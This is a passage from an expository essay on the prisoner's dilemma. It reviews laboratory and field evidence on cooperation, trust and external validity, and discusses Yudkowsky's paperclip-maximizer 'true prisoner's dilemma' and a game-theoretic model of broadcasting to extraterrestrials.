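Miettinen and colleagues compared six accounts of what the students might have been maximizing. The first three were selfishness, altruism and inequality aversion. In the fourth, "conditional welfare", the weight a player gives the other's payoff depends on who is ahead. The fifth adds reciprocity by letting that weight fall after the other player defects. In the sixth, a player cares partly about what would happen if the other player followed her strategy too, in the spirit of Kant's categorical imperative.

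A model that allows almost any behaviour will fit almost everyone, so the researchers also scored each model by taking the share of students it fitted and subtracting the share of possible results it allowed. For the comparison in the table, they let preferences differ between the four types of second mover but not within a type.

| Model | Students whose choices fit | Score after the deduction |
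|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | 40% | 0.02 |
| Inequality aversion | 53% | 0.28 |
| Conditional welfare | 76% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | 76% | 0.26 |
| Kantian morality | 70% | 0.33 |

Conditional welfare and reciprocity fit the most students, but the Kantian model has the best score. The ranking changes again under standard statistical methods that allow for random errors and penalize extra parameters. If all the students have the same preferences, inequality aversion does best, and altruism and Kantian morality do no better than selfishness. If the four types have different preferences, conditional welfare and reciprocity do best.

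Three choices from each of 96 people are too few to say with confidence which model is best. Inequality aversion also fits fewer people because Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody's guilt exceeds her envy. When the researchers let preferences vary more finely, dropping this assumption raised the share of students who fitted the model from 60 to 79 percent. The evidence against selfishness and simple altruism is stronger than the evidence for any rival model, because neither can explain why someone would return cooperation and punish defection.

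### Trust and the size of the conflict

Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, combined the results of experiments conducted between 1960 and 2011 on prisoner's dilemmas and similar games for larger groups. Expecting others to cooperate had a correlation of 0.58 with cooperating oneself. A general tendency to trust people, which psychologists measure by asking whether people agree with statements such as "Most people are basically honest", had a correlation of only 0.26. What somebody expects of their partners in a particular game therefore predicts their cooperation better than their general trust in people does.

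The correlation between expecting others to cooperate and cooperating oneself was the same in one-shot and repeated games, which suggests that people don't act on trust mainly to start a profitable relationship. The correlation was weaker when groups played against each other (0.43) than when individuals did (0.60).

The main question for Balliet and Van Lange was whether trust matters more when the players' interests conflict more. They measured conflict in prisoner's dilemmas with an index due to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport:

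(R − P) / (T − S).

The index is close to 1 when players gain a lot from mutual cooperation and little from cheating, and close to 0 when the conflict is severe. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give an index of 0.4. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.65 among studies with an index of 0.33 and 0.45 among studies with an index of 0.50. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, trust was still more closely related to cooperation in games with more conflict after the researchers controlled for the year of publication, payment and the number of rounds. The researchers suggest that people think harder about whether their partner means well when the temptation to cheat is strong.

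The Santa Barbara experiment does not fit this pattern well. Its index rises from 0.17 to 0.67 as the reward rises from $3 to $6. The averages and standard errors that Charness and colleagues report imply correlations of roughly 0.36, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.47 between guesses and choices, so the link was weakest in the game with the most conflict. One experiment with 80 to 100 players per game cannot overturn a meta-analysis of dozens of studies, but its four games differed only in the reward, whereas those studies differed in many ways.

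A plausible reason for the difference is that trust leads to cooperation only if a player wants to cooperate with a cooperator. At a reward of $3, defecting against a cooperator earns an extra $4, and few people may be willing to give that up even if they are certain the other player will cooperate. Trust might then matter most at intermediate levels of conflict, where many people want to cooperate but are unsure of their partners.

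Players can also reduce their partners' doubts before the game starts. Charness and colleagues cite two experiments in which players could commit to paying the other player for cooperating, and these commitments sustained mutual cooperation. Suppose both players in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 make a binding offer of 2.5 points. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 3. If only one cooperates, the defector has to give her 2.5 of his 5 points, so each gets 2.5. If both defect, neither pays and each gets 1. Even a selfish player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

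An unenforceable promise doesn't change the material payoffs, so it can increase cooperation only if the players care about something else, such as cooperating with a cooperator or not lying. Such promises therefore reveal more about people's preferences than enforceable contracts, which could make even two selfish strangers cooperate.

### Learning to cooperate in repeated games

Selfish players can also cooperate without a contract if the game is likely to continue. To test this, experimenters fix the chance of another round and tell the players what it is. In the first experiments of this kind, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, raising that chance had only a modest effect on cooperation. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found a much larger effect. Cooperation was four times as common when the chance of another round was three quarters as in one-shot games.

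In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) argue that the earlier subjects had too little experience. Those subjects played one repeated game under each set of conditions, while subjects in later experiments played many in a row. Their survey combines data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices.

Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with the payoffs from one of the early experiments. When the chance of another round is about one in ten, the estimate falls from 49 percent in a subject's first repeated game to 20 percent in her fifteenth. When the chance is about nine in ten, the estimate rises from 62 to 81 percent. Beginners behave in much the same way in both cases and need practice to respond to the difference.

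Even so, the fact that cooperation would be an equilibrium for selfish players is not enough to make most people cooperate. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the payoffs were 50 for a lone defector, 25 each for mutual defection and 12 for a lone cooperator, and the reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. The third column of the table gives the cooperation rates. The last column is calculated for a selfish player who is choosing between Grim and constant defection and expects her partner to follow one of the two. It gives the chance of meeting a Grim player above which she should choose Grim.

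| Reward | Chance of another round | Cooperation | Chance of a Grim partner needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 10% | Grim never pays |
| 32 | 3/4 | 20% | 81% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 18% | 72% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 59% | 27% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 35% | 38% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 76% | 16% |

In the second and third rows, two selfish players who trusted each other could cooperate for as long as the game lasted. But each would need to be very confident that the other would cooperate, and the cooperation rate was only about 20 percent. Cooperation was common only when a fairly small chance of a cooperative partner was enough to justify the risk of cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette similarly conclude in their survey that cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is a good choice despite considerable uncertainty about what the other player will do.

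Trust is therefore important in repeated games even if nobody cares about anyone else. When players expect to meet the same partner many more times, high cooperation is poor evidence of altruism or a sense of fairness, because selfish players also have a reason to cooperate.

When everyone knows which round will be the last, as the RAND players did, selfish players need a different reason to cooperate. A standard explanation is that they want to build a reputation. If there is a small chance that a player is the type who always copies her partner's last move, a selfish player can profit from pretending to be that type until near the end. In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) removed the possibility of building such a reputation by showing players how their partner had behaved in an earlier experiment, yet cooperation went up.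 Players trusted partners with a cooperative record more, but did not trust partners with a bad record any less.

### Confusion, a wish to please, and habit

Cooperation in a one-shot game with a stranger is the most promising evidence that people care about more than their own money, because the players don't expect to deal with each other again. But some cooperators may have misunderstood the game, wanted to please the experimenter or acted out of habit.

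Confusion is the easiest of these to check. In Zurich, the experiment began only after every student had answered a set of control questions correctly, and the second movers only had to choose between two known divisions of money. Of the second movers, 36 rewarded cooperation and punished defection, while only 6 did the opposite. Confusion is unlikely to explain this difference, because the two groups would have been about the same size if the students had picked their two responses at random.

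Confusion is unlikely to explain why 60 percent of the students in Santa Barbara cooperated when the reward was $6. The experimenters went through every possible outcome aloud before the students chose, though a few high-scoring students may still have misread the table. Among students with the same reward and expectations, Charness and colleagues found that an extra 100 points on the SAT, the American college admission test, went with a cooperation rate about 2.7 percentage points higher, even though students with higher scores expected less cooperation from others. If cooperation were mainly due to confusion, we would expect students with higher scores to cooperate less.

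Neither experiment separates the wish to please the experimenter from other reasons to cooperate. The Santa Barbara instructions called the two moves "A" and "B", so they did not label one as the nice thing to do. Each student also saw only one reward, and could not have known that the researchers hoped for more cooperation at $6 than at $3. But a wish to please could still have raised the four cooperation rates by different amounts. Cooperating with a cooperator costs $4 when the reward is $3 and only $1 when the reward is $6, so a weak desire to look good could be enough at $6 but not at $3.

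In Zurich, the students said how they would respond to each possible first move, which might have suggested to some of them that a good subject gives two different answers. Despite any such pressure, 45 students defected in both cases. A better test would prevent the experimenters from finding out who had chosen what, so that nobody could win their approval.

Habit is harder to rule out. Binmore suspected that beginners treat a one-shot partner like someone they will meet again. Charness and colleagues, who take this idea seriously, compared their one-shot results with those from Dal Bó and Fréchette's repeated games and found that cooperation rose with Rapoport's index at a similar rate in both. We would expect this if people treated one-shot games as part of an ongoing relationship. However, the comparison uses only seven averages, and guilt and reciprocity would also make people cooperate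 more when the reward is higher.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when selfish players could not sustain cooperation in equilibrium, cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience, as it had in earlier one-shot experiments. Subjects may have cooperated at first out of habit or confusion, then unlearned the habit or come to understand the rules. But conditional cooperators would also defect more over time if they kept meeting defectors, even if their preferences and understanding of the game stayed the same.

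Researchers could separate these explanations by letting experienced players move second. A player who has come to defect only because she no longer trusts strangers should still cooperate after seeing the other player cooperate. One who has lost the habit of cooperating, or has realized that defecting earns more, should defect even then. The Zurich students played only once, so we can't tell from their choices which explanation is right.

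Even if habit explains much of the cooperation in one-shot games, the experiments may still be a good guide to how people treat one another elsewhere, because people would be acting in the laboratory as they do with friends and colleagues they expect to see again. But it would be a mistake to infer from their choices how they would treat a stranger once they fully understood that they would never meet again.

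## Evidence from daily life, field studies and high stakes

Even if people bring their ordinary habits into the laboratory, experiments could mislead us about life outside it in two ways. A person's choices in a game may be a poor guide to how she treats people elsewhere. Or her choices may be typical of her, but she may seldom face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have tested the first possibility by studying the same people outside the laboratory, and the second by asking people about their daily dealings with others.

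### Do games predict what a person does elsewhere?

In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List gave six reasons to be careful when generalizing from games like these (summarized in Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*). Subjects know that experimenters are watching, and their choices are unlikely to stay anonymous. They interpret the game in a context that the experimenter cannot fully control. The stakes and the participants differ from those in real life, and the rules limit what players can do and for how long. The first two factors should make people behave better in the laboratory than they would unobserved, while the others could make them behave better or worse.

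Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez ran a direct test in London in 2012. They recruited 363 people to come to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the second day, the participants played several games for money. In one, a player divided £10 with a stranger who had no say. In another, a player could send money to a partner, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. They also played a bargaining game and a game with a common fund, but no prisoner's dilemma.

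On the third day each participant collected £30 in notes and coins, left the laboratory and ran into a research assistant who asked for a favour or a donation. Some participants met an assistant who needed help carrying two boxes to the basement, and 88 percent of them helped. Others met one who asked to borrow a phone, and 70 percent lent theirs. The rest met one who was collecting money. Of those asked to give to a children's charity, 58 percent did, compared with 50 percent for the laboratory itself and 33 percent for an environmental charity.

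Comparing the games' eight measures of behaviour with the five situations gives 40 correlations. Only one was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, although about two would be expected by chance. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, none remained significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The games were slightly better at predicting people's reports of their own past good deeds, but none of those correlations was above 0.2.

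This is weaker evidence against the games than it seems. Each participant faced only one request, so no correlation is based on more than 73 people, and some are based on about half of a group of 50. Even with all 50, a correlation has to be at least about 0.28 to be significant. Only six people refused to carry the boxes, so participants hardly differed in the behavior the games were supposed to predict.

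Larger numbers of studies also show only a weak link between behaviour in the games and behaviour outside them. The published version of the study, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), includes a review of earlier research. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7 percent of the correlations between games and field behaviour in that review were significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. This means that a person's behaviour in a game accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour outside. The true figure may be lower, because studies that find a correlation are easier to publish than studies that find none.

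### Better measurements and closer matches

A single choice between cooperating and defecting is a crude measure of how cooperative a person is. It groups somebody who nearly defected with somebody who would never consider it. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioural Consistency Within the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found considerable consistency in people's choices across different versions of the game, so adding up several choices should give a better measure.

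Cooperation in laboratory games predicts prosocial behaviour in daily life to some extent. In Belgium, 178 psychology students played eight one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different partner. The games varied in their stakes and in Rapoport's index, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The students then played eight games with a common fund (public goods games) and eight in which a group could take from a shared pool (commons games). They also completed twelve measures of prosocial behaviour, from offering to give blood to buying energy-saving appliances. The table gives the correlations between the games and these measures, with averages where there are several.

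| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game, one behaviour | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Eight games, one behaviour | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Eight games, twelve behaviours combined | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

A correlation of 0.28 still leaves more than 90 percent of the variation unexplained. It may also overstate how well the games predict everyday behaviour, because most of that behaviour was self-reported. A student who wanted to look generous could have cooperated in the games and exaggerated her good deeds in the questionnaire.

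Another way to improve prediction is to make the game more like the situation it is meant to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez started with an anonymous division of money between students, then replaced the other student with a recipient in real need, had participants earn the money first, and finally had them meet someone face to face. As the game grew more like a request for a donation, it predicted much better whether the same people would give to a charity collector on campus. But the changes did not help to predict who would follow a link about volunteering a few weeks later. Generosity seems to depend heavily on the situation, so a game that predicts one kind well may be of little use for predicting another.

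Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List that most experiments are meant to test general principles, not to forecast what happens in a particular place. He also argued that laboratory and field results usually agree when the settings are well matched. One of the more convincing examples is Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt's study of people who fish for shrimp in a shared lake in Brazil. Those who contributed more to a common fund in an experiment also made larger holes in their traps, which let young shrimp escape.

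Camerer's first point is a good defence of many experiments, but not of economists who use games to measure how altruistic or trusting particular people are. The students in Santa Barbara cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid more, and this could be true of people in general even if nobody could predict from the results which students would help a stranger with a heavy box.

Many economists expect to learn about specific settings from the games. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) found that 34 of 52 articles in leading economics journals linked the games to situations outside the laboratory, including tipping and bargaining between spouses. They complain that there is no agreed list of situations in which a given game should predict behaviour. If a game does not correlate with some behaviour, a defender can say it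 was never meant to predict that behaviour, and if it does, it is easy to find an analogy that explains why.

### How often do interests conflict?

The prisoner's dilemma would be a poor model of daily life if people rarely faced one, even if they behaved the same way inside and outside the laboratory. Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, investigated this by sending Dutch volunteers seven messages a day for a week, each with a link to a short questionnaire about the last situation they had experienced with someone else. In the first study, 139 couples described 6,766 situations with each other. In the second, 284 individuals described 7,248 situations with anybody, from relatives to strangers.

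The volunteers rated each situation on a five-point scale, using statements such as "Our preferred outcomes in this situation are conflicting." Only 7.25 percent of the situations in the first study, and 9.45 percent in the second, scored above the midpoint for conflict. The volunteers also rated how costly or beneficial their own behaviour had been to the other person, and described it as costly in about 5 percent of situations in each study.

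People didn't necessarily choose C 95 percent of the time, because that figure includes behaviour that people rated as neutral. Behaviour can also benefit someone without requiring a sacrifice, as when a woman makes a pot of tea because she wants some herself and pours her husband a cup.

The link between conflict and cooperation is more informative. In the second study, a situation with one standard deviation more conflict went with 0.28 standard deviations less cooperation. Mood might explain part of this, since someone who is annoyed may both see more conflict and judge her own behavior more harshly. When one partner's rating of the conflict was compared with the other partner's account of his or her own behavior, the relationship was weaker, at 0.13, but did not disappear.

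Volunteers in the second study also played one-shot games with strangers. They cooperated 56 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent in Chicken and 82 percent in a Stag Hunt. Before learning the results, they rated the conflict in each game on the same scale they would use for daily life. The average ratings were 3.23, 3.20 and 2.25, respectively. The median rating for everyday situations was 2, so Columbus and colleagues conclude that ordinary life resembles a Stag Hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma.

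However, the rating of 3.23 is a reason to be careful with the headline figures. It is barely above the midpoint of 3, even though the players were looking at a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs written down. Given how widely the ratings varied, perhaps 40 or 50 percent of the players rated the game at or below the midpoint. If they judged everyday situations the same way, counting only situations rated above the midpoint would miss a large share of the prisoner's dilemmas and include many games of Chicken, which players rated almost the same.

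Laboratory partners are usually strangers, and people see more conflict with strangers than with friends. Van Lange and Columbus (2021), in *Vitamin S*, report that 13 percent of the 728 situations with strangers were above the midpoint for conflict. They take this as evidence that dealings with strangers are mostly benign. But it also means that only about 95 of the more than 7,000 situations in the second study, or just over 1 percent, combined a stranger with a clear conflict of interest, which is the combination most prisoner's dilemma experiments examine.

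*Prosocial and punishment behaviors in everyday life* (Balliet, Molho and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a German study, *Trust in Everyday Life*, in which people reported on their dealings with others five times a day for five days. Their behaviour in a trust game with strangers predicted how much they trusted strangers in daily life, but not how much they trusted people close to them. They trusted others less when interests conflicted, and in those situations trust was also a better predictor of whether they behaved well. The last result agrees with Balliet and Van Lange's analysis of laboratory games, but not with the pattern in Santa Barbara.

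### Whose interests did people report?

The Dutch figures are hard to interpret mainly because a volunteer's rating of her interests may already include her concern for the other person. Columbus and colleagues use the example of Ahmad and Bouke, who share a home that needs cleaning. Suppose cleaning counts as cooperating and the payoffs in comfort are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. If each values the other's comfort more than two thirds as much as their own, both want to clean regardless of what the other does. They would probably tell a researcher that their interests did not conflict, although in terms of comfort alone they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

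Columbus and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest four reasons why people might see little conflict in a situation that objectively has a lot. They may care about the other person, expect to meet again, expect the other to cooperate, or know that some institution rewards cooperation. Only the first reason involves concern for the other person, and the ratings do not separate the four.

Volunteers described everyday situations after they had ended, which may also have affected the ratings. A couple who had disagreed about dinner and then found something they both liked might have remembered no conflict.

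The ratings are therefore much better evidence of how often people feel they are in conflict than of how often their material interests conflict. Felt conflict may be what we need to know to predict behaviour. But to predict what would happen if the same people stopped caring about each other, we would need to know how often their material interests conflict, and nobody has measured that.

Conflicts can still be important when they are rare. Among the couples, a partner's cooperation increased trust more when interests conflicted than when they coincided. This makes sense, because even a selfish partner will help when it suits him. Couples who experienced more conflict during the week were also less committed to each other a week after it ended.

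### Cooperation for large sums

Laboratory stakes are usually a few dollars, and people may be willing to pay a few dollars for a clear conscience. Television producers have run the experiment with amounts that no university could afford. John List studied the American show *Friend or Foe?*, and Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied a British show called *Golden Balls*. In both, two contestants who have built up a jackpot together secretly choose whether to share it or try to take it all. In *Golden Balls* the choices are "split" and "steal". If the jackpot is J, the payoffs are:

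| | Other splits | Other steals |
|---|---|---|
| Split | J/2, J/2 | 0, J |
| Steal | J, 0 | 0, 0 |

About half the contestants cooperated on *Friend or Foe?*, where the jackpots ranged from $200 to several thousand dollars or more. On *Golden Balls*, the average jackpot was over $20,000, and 53 percent chose to split. Rapoport's index is 0.5 for these payoffs, whatever the jackpot. In Santa Barbara, 51 percent cooperated in the game with the same index, played for a few dollars.

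The size of the jackpot still mattered on *Golden Balls*. Contestants were especially likely to split jackpots that looked small beside the show's largest prizes, even if they would have seemed large in ordinary life. Van den Assem and his colleagues call these "big peanuts". People therefore seem to judge stakes partly by comparison, so $5 may not feel small in a laboratory where everyone plays for that amount.

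These results are evidence against the idea that people stop cooperating as soon as large sums are at stake. They are a particular problem for Rabin's model, because if the kind of reciprocity he describes were the only motive, cooperation should disappear once the jackpot is large enough.

But the game is only a weak prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose partner steals gets nothing whether she splits or steals. A selfish contestant who is certain that her partner will steal has no reason to steal too, and may split just to look good on television. If she is even slightly altruistic, she will prefer to split so that her partner gets the money. Some of the 53 percent who split may therefore have expected their partners to steal, so we can't conclude that they preferred sharing the jackpot to taking it.

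Inequality-averse contestants, by contrast, should split only if they are fairly confident that the other will. But Van den Assem and his colleagues found that contestants were not noticeably more likely to split when they had reason to expect their partner to do so. This differs from the conditional cooperation in Zurich, though nobody asked the contestants what they expected, and it must be hard to tell whether a stranger who promises to split in front of a studio audience will keep that promise.

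The shows have far higher stakes than laboratory experiments, but they also increase the scrutiny that worried Levitt and List. A contestant who steals £10,000 does it in front of her friends, her employer and a national television audience. She may split because her reputation is worth more to her than the extra £5,000. We would need equally large jackpots and complete privacy to find out how much people would give up for a partner's sake alone.

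### A fishery

The shows have clear rules and two players, but most social problems that people call prisoner's dilemmas have neither. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described one such problem in the inshore fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast. In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers were competing for the best spots. They wasted effort trying to get there first, and sometimes they fought.

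This is easy to model as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means taking turns at the good spots and defecting means racing for them, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The matrix partly describes the situation in Alanya in those years, but it leaves out most of what the fishers could do about it.

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out, among other things, the option to leave. A fisher who can earn the equivalent of 2 points further along the coast, or in a job on land, will leave if he expects everyone to race, so racing is no longer always his best choice.

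People can also choose their partners. A fisher can choose his crew, though not who else has a licence, and in most of daily life the choice is wider. Balliet and colleagues describe a diary study in which 257 Dutch people recorded 1,507 occasions when someone broke a social norm. When the offender was a stranger, people rarely retaliated in the direct ways common in experiments. Those with less power than the offender were more inclined to gossip or keep their distance. Being able to avoid cheats may be one reason why the Dutch volunteers reported so little conflict.

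Gossip gives fishers a reputation to protect, because a fisher who cheats one neighbour can lose the cooperation of all the others. In another study that Balliet and colleagues describe, people who heard that an acquaintance was untrustworthy valued the relationship less and were then less willing to help that person. The threshold for cooperation in a repeated game assumes that only the victim retaliates, so where people gossip, it may overstate how often the same two people need to meet.

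Law can change the payoffs directly. If a fisher who races faces an average fine of more than 2 points, taking turns becomes the better choice whatever the others do. If the police catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be above 20 points to average more than 2. A weaker law, with an average fine between 1 and 2 points, turns the game into Chicken, in which a fisher who expects the others to obey will race.

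The fishers of Alanya made their own rules. Every September they drew lots for a list of named fishing spots, far enough apart that one boat's nets would not block the next. Each day until January, every boat moved one spot to the east, and after that they moved west, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They left copies of the list with the mayor and the local police, but did most of the enforcement themselves, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there early and notice anybody who had taken it. Ostrom thought theorists who treated such people as prisoners were wrong to assume that they couldn't change the game.

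Finally, the matrix treats its payoffs as known, but nobody at Alanya knew how bad a day of racing would be. If the fights were bad enough to make mutual racing worse than giving way, the fishers were playing Chicken from the start.

Fishers may not know what the others have done, either. A poor catch could mean that a neighbour has been cheating or that the fish have moved. Suppose two fishers follow Grim with a three-quarters chance of another round, and in one round out of ten they wrongly conclude that someone has cheated. Their expected payoff falls from 12 points to about 10. That is still more than the 8 points a cheat can expect, but it would drop below 8 if false alarms occurred in more than a third of the rounds. The rotation at Alanya largely avoided this problem, because everyone could see whether a boat was in its assigned place.

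## A thought experiment: a partner who shares none of our values

Experimenters cannot remove people's concern for each other to see how they would play without it. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested imagining a partner whose gains nobody could care about.

Yudkowsky was unhappy with the usual story of two suspects. In his version of it, each serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, she goes free and her partner serves three years. The story works only if both suspects are entirely selfish, and Yudkowsky thinks readers cannot pretend to be. They have a sense of fairness, honour and sympathy, and they can't ignore it on request, just as jurors can't forget how events turned out. They like mutual silence best, so they wonder how to get both suspects to stay silent. Someone in a real prisoner's dilemma would wonder how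 to keep her partner quiet while she testified.

About half the students in Zurich chose to exploit a cooperator, so they wouldn't have to pretend to be selfish when imagining themselves in the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma. The other half wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma at all, because they would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates.

### Substance S

Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humanity can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximizer, a machine from another universe whose one goal is to have more paperclips in that universe. The machine can make paperclips from substance S. Just before contact ends for good, each side has one chance to seize more of the substance, but seizing it destroys some. A side cooperates by not trying to seize more.

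| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the maximizer does, humanity saves another billion people by defecting and costs the maximizer two paperclips. Whatever humanity does, the maximizer gains a paperclip by defecting and costs humanity two billion lives. Both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. (If a paperclip takes as much of the substance as a billion cures, there are four units to share when nobody seizes anything, and each seizure destroys one. As the first reader to comment remarked, those must be pretty big paperclips.)

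The numbers are the same as in the prison story, but they measure different things. If each suspect's score is three minus the years served, mutual silence gives 2 each, mutual testimony gives 1 each, and a lone testifier gets 3 while the partner gets 0. A suspect who cares about her partner's years in prison more than half as much as her own will stay silent, whatever she expects him to do. Someone who cooperated with the maximizer for the same reason would have to value a paperclip in another universe at more than half a billion lives.

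### Why the details matter

Yudkowsky stipulates that the maximizer feels nothing. It gets no pleasure from paperclips and no pain from losing them, and it would not feel betrayed if humanity cheated it. If it could suffer, we might care about it even though we didn't care about its paperclips.

It also cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humanity cannot bargain by offering to make paperclips in ours or threatening to destroy them. Without this condition there would hardly be a dilemma, because humans could make billions of paperclips and trade them for the whole supply of the substance.

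The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Humanity therefore owes the maximizer nothing, bears it no grudge and has no record from which to predict its move. Neither side has future cooperation to protect, so a strategy like Grim is no use.

The game would have the same structure with two trillion paperclips at stake instead of a couple. Yudkowsky says he chose the numbers to make readers indignant that anyone would trade billions of lives for a couple of paperclips. An indignant reader doesn't have to be told to prefer the outcome in which only humanity defects. The maximizer cares as little about human deaths as we do about paperclips.

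### What the case shows

A reader who would stay silent in the prison story but defect against the maximizer would probably be staying silent partly for the other prisoner's sake. She can't tell how much this mattered, because the stakes have also changed. She might accept a year in prison only because she dislikes cheating, and still refuse to let a billion people die to avoid cheating.

A cleaner comparison would keep the stakes the same but replace the maximizer with a second planet of humans, who have four billion patients of their own. If she would cooperate with them but not with the maximizer, the obvious explanation is that she cares about the people who would get the cure.

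Yudkowsky says that we prefer to save three billion people and let the maximizer have nothing, "leaving aside the actions that produced it". But some people care about those actions, and someone who thinks it wrong to cheat anyone, even a machine that cannot mind, may prefer to cooperate with the maximizer if it cooperates. The Kantian model that Miettinen and colleagues tested in Zurich describes a player who might do so. A player with this preference is not in a true prisoner's dilemma even here, although there may be few such people when a billion lives are at stake.

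The thought experiment gives readers the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma but leaves open whether humanity should defect. When a commenter concluded that it should, Yudkowsky answered, "I didn't say I would defect." If both sides follow the usual reasoning and defect, a billion people die who would have lived if both had cooperated. There are also arguments for cooperating that do not depend on valuing what the other player gets.

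### Don't textbooks already say this?

The economist Robin Hanson replied that the numbers in a payoff table should already reflect everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. He said most textbooks and lectures get this right, but students misunderstand it however often their teachers repeat it. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), for instance, notes beside its table for the two prisoners that the payoffs represent preferences, not real gains or losses.

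Yudkowsky answered that he was complaining about the illustration, not the definition. He argued that telling students the numbers are utilities does little good while the example is about years in prison or dollars. Hanson agreed that the paperclip case makes the point clearer, but he would still start an introductory course with the prisoners, because most students need a simple, vivid example before they can follow a subtler one.

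The two agree about the theory and differ only about how to teach it. One could settle the question by teaching the dilemma to one class with prisoners and to another with paperclips, then asking both what a player who feels sorry for her partner should do. Weibull complained that experimental economists, who know the definition well, make the mistake too. This suggests that stating the definition correctly is not enough, which supports Yudkowsky.

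### Partners who feel, care or hate

Unlike the maximizer, real aliens or AI systems might have feelings, which would give us a reason to value their payoffs. Mild sympathy would not change humanity's choice, though, because to cooperate we would have to care more about the maximizer losing two paperclips than about a billion deaths. Our sympathy would not make the maximizer care about us either. If it suffered terribly from a shortage of paperclips but still wanted only paperclips, it would defect, and humanity would save nobody by cooperating out of pity.

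Its values might also overlap with ours. If the maximizer defects, it gains one paperclip and two billion more people die, so it would cooperate if it valued two billion lives at more than one paperclip. Giving human lives even that little value would change the goal of a creature that values only paperclips.

Some people who favour sending messages to the stars expect advanced aliens to be altruistic. The astronomer and novelist David Brin writes in *The Dangers of First Contact* (2009) that he would be more confident of this if altruism were more common in nature on Earth. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced alien civilization we meet will probably be an AI and a threat to our existence. If so, the alien and the machine in Yudkowsky's essay may be the same partner. But Brin's evidence comes from a single planet and Naudé's argument is also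 a thought experiment, so we can't learn much from either about how likely a partner with none of our values is.

The maximizer is only indifferent to us, but a partner could also be hostile. Suppose it hated human beings so much that it valued preventing a billion cures more than gaining a paperclip. It would then prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and humanity would have nothing to offer by cooperating. This would not be a true prisoner's dilemma, which requires that both sides can gain from cooperation.

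### Should we broadcast?

Researchers who study contact with extraterrestrials have had to choose payoffs for them, and few have chosen anything like paperclips. De Vladar (2012), in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, asks whether humanity should send messages to other stars or only listen for them. Listening counts as defecting and broadcasting as cooperating. Humanity's payoffs are:

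| | They only listen | They broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| We only listen | 0 | 1 + c |
| We broadcast to communicative aliens | −c | ρ |
| We broadcast to belligerent aliens | −c − e | ρ |

Here c is the cost of broadcasting, ρ is the value of contact when both sides broadcast, and e is the loss from being exploited by belligerent aliens who have heard us when we have not heard them. If contact is worth no more than detecting a signal (ρ = 1), the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone listens and nobody broadcasts, which might explain why we have heard nothing.

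De Vladar says that the game with belligerent aliens is a prisoner's dilemma too, but by his own payoffs it is one only if ρ is less than 1 + c. Above that, it is an assurance game. In one of his examples, c is 1, ρ is 200 and e is 1,000. Humanity should then broadcast to communicative aliens if the chance that they are broadcasting too is above 0.5 percent. The chance has to be above 83 percent with belligerent aliens, and above 72 percent if the two types are equally common. In a true prisoner's dilemma, humanity would do better to stay silent whichever type it faced.

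To deal with this uncertainty, de Vladar averages over all possible proportions of communicative and broadcasting civilizations, treating each proportion as equally likely. He recommends broadcasting to a fraction of stars of roughly 2(c + 1)/e. He puts the benefit, c + 1, at 0.1 to 1 billion euros, and the cost of exploitation, e, at about 10 trillion dollars, ten times an estimate of the cost of the Iraq war. On these figures, he recommends that humanity send messages to between 10 and 100 of the million or so stars in a detailed survey, or fewer if most of them have no inhabitants.

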